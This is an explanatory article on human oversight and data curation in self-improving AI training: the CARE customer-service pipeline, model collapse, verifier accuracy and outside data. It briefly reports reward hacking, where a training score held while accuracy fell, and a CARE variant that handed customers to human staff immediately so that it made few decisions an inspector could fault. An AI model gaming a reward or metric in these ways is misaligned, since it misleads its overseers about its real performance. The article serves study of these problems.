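# Human oversight and data curation in self-improving AI training

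## How a self-improving training pipeline works and where people act in it

A self-improving training pipeline is a process in which an AI model produces some of the data, scores, code or decisions used to train that model or its successor. Most work on such pipelines concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers have relied on people to write examples for these models, grade their answers and decide which version to release. That labour is expensive, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to do without it: once a model performs about as well as the people who grade it, their feedback may contain too little information to improve it further.

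Parts of the process are already ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on models that revise their own answers, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. It cites a report that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. How much human oversight such a process needs is an open question. Oversight here means the ability to notice a fault in a system, decide that it is a fault, and stop or correct it.

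### The stages of training

Training begins with collecting text, much of it from the internet. Developers and data workers remove duplicates and harmful material, balance topics and languages, and put the rest into a uniform format. This choosing, filtering, correcting and weighting of data is called curation. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict how each text continues. The training program keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but treats an instruction as one more text to complete.

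Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers show it prompts paired with good responses written by a demonstrator, and training raises the probability of the words in those responses. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, notes that this method can teach anything someone can demonstrate, but that a perfect imitator is only as good as the demonstrator.

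In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nearly all of Verma's runs use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with the others on the same question. For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets a maths problem right in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. After a rescaling step, training makes the above-average answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

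Rewards come from two main sources. For qualities such as helpfulness, people compare answers and record which they prefer, and each recorded judgement is called a label. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers then train a separate network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which answer people would favour, and use it to score new output in people's place. For mathematics or code, a program can often score the output by running tests or comparing an answer with a known result. A person or program that accepts or rejects output in this way is called a verifier.

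Flattery has no effect on a verifying program, but the person who wrote the program may have made it check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take far less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or simulation generates, has recently reduced that labour.

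### One turn of the loop

A self-improving pipeline repeats these later stages using the model's own output as raw material. Real systems merge or reorder the steps, but one round usually includes the following.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Problems come from users, a fixed collection or the model's own proposals | Set the goal; write seed tasks and rules of conduct |
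| Generate attempts | The current model answers, or acts in a real or simulated setting | Write seed examples; limit the tools within reach |
| Judge | A verifier, a reward model or another AI model scores the attempts | Label answers; build the test; settle unclear cases |
| Select data | Filters remove errors, duplicates and over-represented cases | Set the filters and quotas; audit samples |
| Train | The training program updates the weights | Choose the method; stop a failing run |
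| Evaluate | The new model faces cases kept out of training | Build the evaluation and guard it from leaks |
| Release | The new model replaces the old one, or the old one stays | Approve or refuse |

Much of the work in the right-hand column happens once, before the loop starts, and can determine whether the loop works at all. Verma's first run got zero reward for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. A later search agent stalled for a similar reason until a few hundred well-formed examples taught it to write a proper search query. Other work recurs in every turn of the loop, such as labelling new answers or approving a release. People can also monitor the loop from outside, auditing samples from a running system and stepping in when something looks wrong.

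Researchers disagree about how much of this must continue after launch. Yang and colleagues picture a future in which humans "only bootstrap the system", and they define self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, though it may use outside verifiers, teacher models and automated evaluators. Chen and colleagues sort existing work into three groups by the role people keep. In the first, a human in the loop reviews each change. In the second, a human on the loop leaves the scoring to an automatic signal but audits the outcomes and controls deployment. In the third, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall into the second group.

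### CARE, a system in commercial use

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this middle kind at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's customer-service agent handles missing items, late orders and refunds in seven markets, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong. Keeta had been using OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4 and wanted to replace it with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion weights that would keep learning from its own mistakes.

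People made many decisions before the first round. Business owners wrote the procedures that define a correct refund or cancellation. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.4's past conversations, and the examples of tone came from conversations by human support staff. Automated filters then removed conversations in which, for example, the agent claimed to have contacted a courier but the record showed no contact. The team also spread the training budget across regions and types of complaint, because a single type had made up 37.8% of one early sample.

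Fine-tuning on this material produced a first version that completed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the untuned model. But inspection of the same simulated conversations confirmed faults in 6.42% of them, compared with 5.59% for the untuned model. The model had learned the business process by copying old conversations, but it had not learned to avoid the errors it made when acting on its own.

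Each cycle starts from those errors. The current model handles part of the live traffic, so customers supply the tasks and the model's conversations with them are the attempts. A more capable outside model inspects these conversations around the clock. It ranks suspicious ones, then analyses a selection in depth, and an independent reviewer challenges the analysis. The inspectors cannot see which version of the model produced a conversation or how earlier checks rated it. A case counts as a failure only when the reviewer confirms it and the evidence is complete. Unclear cases may go to a person for review and do not enter training as failures.

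A confirmed failure can be caused by a tool or a written procedure rather than the model. In one conversation, a Saudi customer named a merchant and complained that an order they had paid for was never confirmed. The agent reported on a different merchant's order, which had been delivered three days earlier. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but displayed the same old order for confirmation. The inspection confirmed the failure, but the software tool that identifies the customer's order had also kept returning the old one. The outside model therefore has to diagnose the cause before any training. If a tool or a written procedure is at fault, engineers or the owners of that component repair it, and the case is kept out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

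When the model is at fault, the outside model goes back to the first wrong decision and proposes the smallest correction that the agent could have justified with the information it had at that moment. A separate verifier accepts or rejects the correction. A frozen copy of the in-house model then acts as the teacher and receives the diagnosis and the correction. The copy in training, the student, receives neither and writes its own reply to the original situation. At each word or word fragment, the training program sums *q* log(*q*/*p*) over the teacher's 32 most likely choices, where *q* is the teacher's probability for a choice and *p* is the student's. It counts a negative sum as zero and adjusts the student to reduce the result. The latest round used 280 corrections.

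The new version next faces 559 simulated cases, which a program compiles from the current written procedures and then freezes. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the order in the right state, whatever it tells the customer. The outside model's inspection procedure then goes over the transcripts. If *A* is the percentage of cases passed and *B* the percentage with confirmed faults, the combined score is

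*S* = ½[*A* + (100 − *B*)].

The new version must at least match the deployed one on *S*. People choose the formula for *S*, a contribution that can look minor. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the same corrections with a different method, direct preference optimization, the model began handing customers to human staff in its first reply. It therefore made almost no decisions that an inspector could fault, and its fault rate was 1.88%, slightly better than the released version's 1.97%. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, which lowered its *S* to 56.61, compared with 96.07 for the released version.

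A candidate that passes this step goes through a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person approves each promotion. The approver seems to have some discretion. The first three versions from the loop served customers while their satisfaction ratings were 3 to 8 points below GPT-5.4's, so the live comparison cannot simply have required candidates to match it.

Between training rounds, business owners revise the procedures whenever they like. Each revision is immediately included in the deployed model's instructions, but the model's weights don't change until the next round. The previous version remains available as a fallback.

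Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed faults fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of simulated cases passed rose much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%, and stayed below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, but that lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47).

The same inspection procedure finds the failures to train on and measures the result, though on separate cases, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well its verdicts agree with those of human annotators. Some of the fall in confirmed faults may therefore reflect a closer fit to the inspector's standards. The customers' ratings don't have this problem, but they support only a claim of parity with GPT-5.4.

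Jiang and colleagues call their system "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". The model supplies the mistakes and acts as its own teacher, but it does not determine what counts as a mistake.

### Two claims to test

CARE argues that a model that diagnosed its own failures during training would reinforce its own errors, so it keeps the judging outside that model. This reasoning supports using an independent judge, but not necessarily a human one, and in CARE the judge is usually another AI model.

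An independent check is a test of output whose result the model being trained does not determine. Human experts, proof checkers and laboratory experiments can all provide one. A pipeline is a closed loop if its examples and judgements both come from the model being trained and nothing outside the model corrects them. A system that trains on machine-checked proofs may run for months without human review and still not be a closed loop, because the model does not determine whether a proof is valid. Human approval adds very little independence if a manager approves every release based on the model's own report.

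Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". They rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by tests that run code, then reward models and AI judges, and finally the model's own confidence. In their survey, systems with stronger checks improve more, though Chen and colleagues present this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. If they are right, the most reliable checks are programs. But their ranking takes the goal as given, and people can't use a proof checker to decide which theorems are worth proving.

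Two claims therefore need separate evidence:

1. A self-improving pipeline needs some check that the model does not control.
2. That check must be a human.

If a closed loop kept improving round after round without the loss of diversity and accuracy known as model collapse, that would be evidence that an independent check isn't needed. The case for a human check in particular would be weaker if pipelines with only machine checks did as well as those with people in them, especially on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

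## Why copying its own output does not improve a model

The simplest closed loop has no judge. A model writes a large body of text, a successor learns to predict that text, and the successor then writes the training text for the next model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that nothing in this process steers it towards a better model. Their argument depends on a few premises, and its conclusion does not apply to a pipeline such as CARE, which violates one of them.

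### The best copy is the original

Let *Q* be the probabilities that the current model gives to its possible outputs, and let *R* be the successor's. Language models usually learn by log-loss: for each training example *x*, the successor pays a penalty of −log *R*(*x*), which grows as the probability it gave to *x* shrinks. If the examples come from *Q*, the average penalty is

E[−log *R*(*x*)] = *H*(*Q*) + KL(*Q*‖*R*).

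The first term, the entropy of *Q*, measures how unpredictable the current model's outputs are and does not depend on the successor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *R* departs from *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when *R* equals *Q*, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. A successor trained on these answers has an average loss of 0.97 bits if it reproduces the same probabilities. If it answers Canberra 90% of the time, it is right more often, but its loss is 1.42 bits because it gives only 10% probability to Sydney, which makes up 40% of its training data. Training would push it back towards 60%.

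This result assumes that the successor trains on the model's unfiltered outputs and that its objective rewards only matching them. If a verifier first deletes the Sydney answers, the target is no longer *Q*, and the improvement comes from the verifier. Zenil and colleagues count any such filter as part of the learning system, so their result is not an objection to pipelines that select or correct their data.

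The derivation also assumes that the successor can reproduce *Q* exactly. A real network learns some patterns more easily than others, and over many generations this can reshape the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses a simplified kind of network in which successive learners, each trained on generated data, can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. A closed loop can therefore change in ways that look like progress, but the structure comes from the learner's own biases and is an improvement only where those biases match the real world.

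### Diversity lost to sampling

A real successor learns from a finite sample. In the simplest case, a model draws *N* outputs from a fixed list of possible outputs, and the next generation uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities. One measure of diversity is the chance that two independent outputs differ, *V* = 1 − Σ*q*ᵢ², where *q*ᵢ is the probability of output *i*. For the 60/40 model above, *V* is 0.48.

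The frequency of output *i* in the sample equals *q*ᵢ on average, but it varies from sample to sample with variance *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)/*N*. Its expected square is therefore a little larger than *q*ᵢ². Summing over all outputs gives

E[*V*ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/*N*) *V*ₜ.

Larger samples slow the loss of diversity but don't stop it. With *N* = 100, each generation keeps an average of 99% of the previous generation's diversity, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. With *N* = 1,000, about 90% remains after 100 generations and about 37% after 1,000.

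Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it's absent no later generation can bring it back. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a process must end with one output repeated for ever, and that each output's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability. In the Australian example, 60% of long runs would end with a model that outputs only Canberra, and 40% with one that outputs only Sydney. Average accuracy across runs would still be 60%, because nothing in the process favours the true answer.

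A neural network is less brittle than this list of frequencies because it can often produce a sentence that resembles its training examples without matching any of them. So Zenil and colleagues limit the formula to pure resampling and don't offer it as a forecast for language models.

### The data-processing inequality

A more general objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *Y* the data a learner has about it, and *Z* anything computed from *Y* without further contact with *X*. The data-processing inequality is

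*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If a training corpus holds no evidence about the result of some experiment, a model can't discover that result by generating more text from the corpus.

A model may still become more capable by working on what it already has, because the inequality only sets an upper limit and a learner may be far below it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 at an unknown position and 0 everywhere else. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains 10 bits of information about the position. A reader who checks half of the entries gains 5.5 bits on average and can gain the rest by reading on, though nothing has been added to the list. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who knows the number still has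 to work them out.

In a small experiment, researchers gave several programs the first 16 digits of binary sequences generated by 48 hidden rules and asked for the next 64 digits. One program averaged the predictions of every candidate rule that fitted the 16 digits, and its accuracy rose to 74.8% as it searched longer rules. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits reached 54.4%, hardly better than guessing. More computation therefore extracted more from the same evidence. However, the researchers had supplied a library of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right ones, which is a lot of background knowledge.

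The inequality also stops applying in this form once new evidence about *X* arrives, such as a laboratory measurement or a customer's complaint. This evidence adds to the data and raises the limit on what the model can learn about *X*. The inequality therefore limits what a system can learn about the world without new evidence, but it doesn't determine whether a particular pipeline will improve.

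### Collapse in trained models

In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues published the first well-known demonstration of model collapse in language models. They distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They attribute both stages to errors that compound over generations, which come from finite samples, networks that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures.

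Their experiment used OPT-125m, Meta's model with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and predicted the next 64 each time, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset and produced another. The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34.

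Later generations that saw none of the original articles lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" according to the paper. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also, increasingly, text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation trained on artificial text continued it with a mention of a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

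Some of the narrowing may come from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations instead of drawing them at random, so it favored typical phrasing from the start. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training loop degrades a model, but weaker evidence that sampling loss alone is the cause.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on throwing old data away. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the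 old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues grew the all-synthetic dataset to the same size. Performance still fell, though more slowly.

Linear models help explain the pattern because their error can be calculated exactly. If the squared error of the first fit is one unit and each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds another unit, so the total after 100 generations is 100. If the dataset grows but comes entirely from the latest model, generation *i* adds 1/*i* of a unit, and the total after 100 generations is about 5.2 and still rising. If all the data accumulate, the newest batch is one of *i* batches, so its noise enters the fit with weight 1/*i*. The squared error therefore grows by 1/*i*², and the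 total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units.

Accumulating data can limit a model's error without eliminating it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with an image model trained on celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulation produced a worse final model than training on real data alone. Keeping old data protects what a model has learned, but the synthetic data in these tests added little.

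The original stories in the experiment were themselves synthetic, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To remain stable, the loop needed a fixed source that its own errors could not alter, but that source did not have to be human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model collapses if its data can be traced back to an unstable source, but even a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if that data comes from a model with only stable sources.

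### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows model collapse because they define the term differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. Some require a model's average error to rise, but they differ on whether any increase counts or whether it must be catastrophic or unlimited. Others require a change in the model's output, such as vanishing variety, lost rare cases, blurred categories, or invented material that no real data would contain. One concerns whether additional training data still help as much as expected.

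Their clearest example is an image generator whose error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. It would not qualify under the definition used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which requires error to grow without limit.

Averages can also hide a collapse. In the Australian example, the average over many runs stays at 60% Canberra, while almost every run ends with a single answer. Because a developer has only one run to release, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by the probability that a single training run ends at least a set distance from the truth.

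Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each generation. They consider the loss of rare cases the more serious threat. Two of them had also worked on the Gerstgrasser experiments, so they aren't outsiders to the dispute. Their argument about what is realistic also concerns pretraining on web data, where old human text stays available. A self-improving pipeline that trains each round only on its latest outputs is closer to the replacement experiments, even though its weights retain some of what the model learned from earlier data.

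It is also uncertain whether larger models would copy more faithfully and so degrade less. The largest language models in the two main experiments had 125 million weights, about 250 times fewer than the model in CARE. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which increasing the size of models and datasets could amplify collapse. Shumailov and colleagues allowed for either outcome, because a more flexible model can correct for sampling noise or learn the noise as well.

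### How much outside data a loop needs

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Jingwei Chen, 2025) offers a general account of how much outside data can stabilise a loop. In each round, a system draws *m* samples from itself, mixes in a share from an outside source called the entropy reservoir, and fits its next version to the mixture. Without a reservoir, the *m* samples can contain at most *m* different outputs, which caps the diversity they can pass on. With a reservoir, diversity stays above a fixed floor if the reservoir is varied enough, its share never drops below some positive minimum, and the fitting error is small enough.

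Chen tested this on distilgpt2, another small language model. With 10% real data, the model kept both the variety of its text and its ability to predict real text. Without real data, random sampling preserved some variety, but prediction became much worse. A model can therefore stay diverse while losing accuracy, and the theory guarantees only diversity. Uniform random noise counts as a reservoir in the theory, as do human feedback, a teacher model and a web search, and human feedback has no special status among them.

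A minimum share of outside signal is enough for Chen's guarantee, but it is not a requirement. The survey by Chen and colleagues attributes to Zenil the claim that degeneration follows if the outside share shrinks towards zero. In the current version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues call such a formulation too strong, and a short calculation shows why.

Let *P* be the outside distribution that the model should match and αₜ the share it supplies in round *t*, counting from zero. Then

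*Q*ₜ₊₁ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ.

Each round multiplies the gap between model and target by 1 − αₜ. If the shares αₜ are 1/(*t* + 2), the first factors are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so after *t* rounds 1/(*t* + 1) of the gap remains. If the shares are 1/(*t* + 2)², the first factors are 3/4, 8/9 and 15/16, and the fraction remaining after *t* rounds is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which approaches one half.

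| Rounds completed | Latest share, 1/(*t* + 2) schedule | Initial error left | Latest share, 1/(*t* + 2)² schedule | Initial error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |

Both shares shrink towards zero, but only one schedule removes the initial error. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the corrections bring the error ever closer to zero. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … converges to about 0.64, and half of the initial error remains however long the loop runs.

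Zenil and colleagues' guarantee allows the outside share of the data to shrink, but once sampling noise is included, it also requires the number of outside examples per round to keep growing. A developer therefore can't conclude from it that outside data will eventually become unnecessary. In their example, round *t* uses (*t* + 2)² examples. The first round needs only two outside examples, but by the time the outside share has fallen to 1%, a round needs 100 out of 10,000.

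The calculation treats *P* as a fixed and correct target, and training on a mixture can at best bring the model to *P*. If *P* is a collection of human answers that contain mistakes, the loop converges on those mistakes too. Chen and colleagues say that nobody has yet established how much outside signal real systems need to keep improving.

### An outside check without a person

To improve on its sources, a system needs some way to tell a better output from a merely different one. Zenil and colleagues identify the missing element as an independent check, such as a program's measured running time. They argue that the danger comes when nothing independent of the model can correct it, and write that "[t]he problem is not that humans have left the loop".

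An experiment tested the difference with the same 48 hidden rules. Each program started with eight known digits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program added the digit that its preferred rule predicted. It finished with 53.8% accuracy on later digits and identified one of the 48 rules. When an outside source instead revealed the true digit at a random position in each round, accuracy reached 99.0%, and the program identified 42 rules. When the program chose which digit the source revealed, selecting the one that was most uncertain under its leading candidate rules, it identified all 48.

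All three programs agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency couldn't distinguish the loop that was learning from the one that wasn't. The size of the difference is less informative, because the design withheld new facts from the closed loop and gave true ones to the others. The outside source also supplied correct answers, while many verifiers can only reject wrong ones. This makes no difference with binary digits, since rejecting a 0 reveals a 1, but rejecting a bad essay reveals much less about how to write a good one.

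A second model isn't necessarily independent of the first. When Zenil and colleagues compared 26 language models on digit sequences, models from the same family departed from the reference predictions in more similar ways than models from different families did (average correlations of 0.47 and 0.29). They call this finding exploratory because they chose the test after an earlier one had found no family effect. If the finding is confirmed, a judge from the same family as the model it judges may miss some of the same errors.

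A chess program can learn by playing against copies of itself, with no human games and nobody grading its moves, because the rules decide who has won. Training then makes the winning side's moves more likely. This looks like a counterexample to the argument in this section because all the data are synthetic, but the rules still correct the program, which can't turn a loss into a win by becoming more confident. Self-play is also consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best, and self-play is a way of working some of them out.

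Self-play is therefore consistent with the claim that a pipeline needs an independent check, but it counts against the claim that a human must always provide that check. People invented chess and wrote its rules into the program. However, they finished that work before training began, and the program can use the rules to determine the result of any number of games without further human help.

The name "self-play" also covers methods with much weaker external grounding. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN, in which a language model trains against its own previous version and provably converges to the distribution of its original training data, so it is still imitating outside data and is limited by it. They also cite a study in which self-play collapses if the system fails to control which examples enter training or what ties the reward to reality. In another study, open-ended conversations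 between language models drifted into the same patterns whatever the starting topic.

Chess also has the advantage that the definition of winning stays the same throughout training. A system that does scientific research may have to decide which quantities to measure, build new instruments, and replace tests that are no longer useful. If it also controls the new tests, a rising score might only mean that the tests have become easier. Zenil and colleagues would let such a system revise its own tests, as long as something it can't rewrite at the same time, such as a fresh measurement, could still prove the revision wrong.

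## What data curation adds, and where it leads after many rounds

In the earlier example, deleting the Sydney answers improves the successor only because the curator knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Over many rounds, the curator's mistakes can come to matter more than the model's.

### The operations of curation

A program can remove duplicates without judging quality. It compares documents, or runs of words within them, and keeps one copy, so a page copied to a thousand websites doesn't count a thousand times. Filtering for quality discards whole examples that a person or program judges poor and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't supply a right answer that the model never produced. Correction can supply one because the curator rewrites the faulty part, as the outside model in CARE did when it proposed a better decision.

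Balancing changes how often each kind of example appears. Someone has to decide on the right proportions, since the data show only the current ones. Curators can also record where each example came from, without changing the example itself. Developers need these records to tell old human text from a previous model's output, and so to guarantee the share of outside data that prevents model collapse.

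Nobody can read billions of documents, so curators usually build a quality filter from a small sample. People pick out good examples or rate a mixed set, and a classifier learns to predict their judgments. The classifier then scores the whole corpus, and developers keep everything above a chosen cutoff.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public example of curation, the LAION-Aesthetics datasets. People rated a set of generated pictures called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a model learned to predict their ratings, and that model selected images for the datasets. The documentation for the ratings warns that the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from rich Western countries. The model applied their taste to a web-scale collection of images, most of which they had never seen.

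### How good a verifier has to be

A filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out the minimum standard for a simple task in which every example has one of two labels. Let *p* be the share of examples that the generating model labels wrongly, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correctly labelled example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. With unlimited data, and under some assumptions about how the examples are distributed, the new model learns the right rule if *p* is below

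*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

When the generator's error rate is above that threshold, wrong labels outnumber right ones in the filtered data, and the model learns the exact opposite of the right rule. Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a threshold of 75%. If the generator is wrong 70% of the time, 27 correct and 21 wrong examples survive out of every 100 generated. If it is wrong 80% of the time, 18 correct and 24 wrong examples survive.

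The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A verifier that keeps 9% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones has the same threshold, although filling a training set takes ten times as much raw data.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. With a 1% tolerance, its usual answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the network's own probabilities did not reliably identify a right one. The candidate with the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time.

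A new network trained on 10 million of these answers without verification did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. With perfect verification, the new network was nearly twice as accurate as the original. It matched the original at a *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. This threshold is lower than the formula's, which is 0.8 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, possibly because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

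A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. In a second test, Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2 to summarise news articles, then used several methods to select from its summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected the Llama-2 summaries to which it gave the highest probability, the model trained on them was about as good as one trained on a random selection. Llama-2 did better when it applied the same rule to its own summaries.

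Feng and colleagues say this is because *p*\* depends on how the verifier's errors correlate with the generator's, as well as on how good each is separately. The test also used Llama-3 narrowly, since a summary can be probable without being accurate. And the self-selecting loop wasn't fully closed, because Llama-2 had trained on one eighth of the articles and then summarised all of them, so most were new to it.

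The best selector in this test compared each machine summary with one written by a person. A model trained on the top eighth that it selected outperformed a model trained on all the human summaries. Selection can therefore add a lot, but here the selector already had access to the human summaries.

### Generate, verify, retrain

Feng's result covers a single round of selection. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study repeated rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In each round, a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each example, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones.

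Their analysis uses linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients θ that relate an input *x* to an output *y*. The true coefficients are θ\*, and the verifier's knowledge is a ball of radius *r* around its own best guess, θ_c. It accepts an example if

|*y* − *x*ᵀθ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The distance between θ\* and θ_c is the verifier's bias. The radius sets its selectivity, so a smaller *r* means that it rejects more.

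When only one number is unknown, the rule accepts values inside an interval. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's best guess is 10.5, so it accepts values from 9.5 to 11.5. In each round, the model generates a very large number of values from a bell curve centred on its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the accepted values becomes its next estimate.

When a model starts at 12, only 30% of its values are accepted. These all come from the lower half of its curve and average 10.89. The table tracks this model and two others.

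| Rounds completed | Model starting at 12 | Model starting at 10.2 | Model starting at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 10.20 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 10.89 | 10.41 | 10.11 |
| 2 | 10.61 | 10.47 | 10.39 |
| 3 | 10.53 | 10.49 | 10.47 |
| 5 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The first model's error falls from 2 to 0.5. The second starts closer to the truth than the verifier's best guess, and its error grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The third slightly overshoots the truth in its first round, which leaves it almost right, and then gets steadily worse. A developer who evaluated it only after the first round would conclude that the method worked very well.

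With a less selective verifier, the model reaches the same value more slowly. If the verifier accepts anything from 8.5 to 12.5, the model that started at 12 is still at 10.81 after five rounds.

### Lower variance, added bias

Filtering can help because any estimate from limited data contains random error. The verifier rejects more of the values on the side where the model's estimate has drifted, which moves the estimate back towards the verifier's centre and reduces its variance. If that centre is wrong, filtering also adds a systematic error. Yi and colleagues separate the error after one round into three parts: noise from the finite number of synthetic examples, the random error that remains after filtering, and the bias that filtering introduces. More synthetic data reduces only the first part.

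Their formula shows how accurate the verifier must be for a round to help. Suppose the model's first estimate is the average of 100 real measurements, and the verifier's interval is again 2 units wide. If the interval is centred on the truth, one round with plentiful synthetic data cuts the expected squared error by about 91%. If the centre is off by more than about 0.135 units, the round increases the expected error. For an estimate based on 10,000 real measurements, this limit shrinks to about 0.0135 units. A verifier that helps a poor model can therefore damage a good one, so if the loop keeps improving the model, a verifier whose accuracy stays the same will eventually stop helping.

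The theorem about many rounds says that, for some constant ρ between 0 and 1,

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + (sampling noise),

where θₖ is the model's estimate after *k* rounds. The first term shrinks to zero, and so does the noise if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. The model then converges to θ_c, the centre of the verifier's beliefs, wherever it started. In the worked example ρ is about 0.29, so each round removes at least 71% of the remaining distance to 10.5. Without a verifier there is no such pull, and extra synthetic data can only slow the accumulation of noise.

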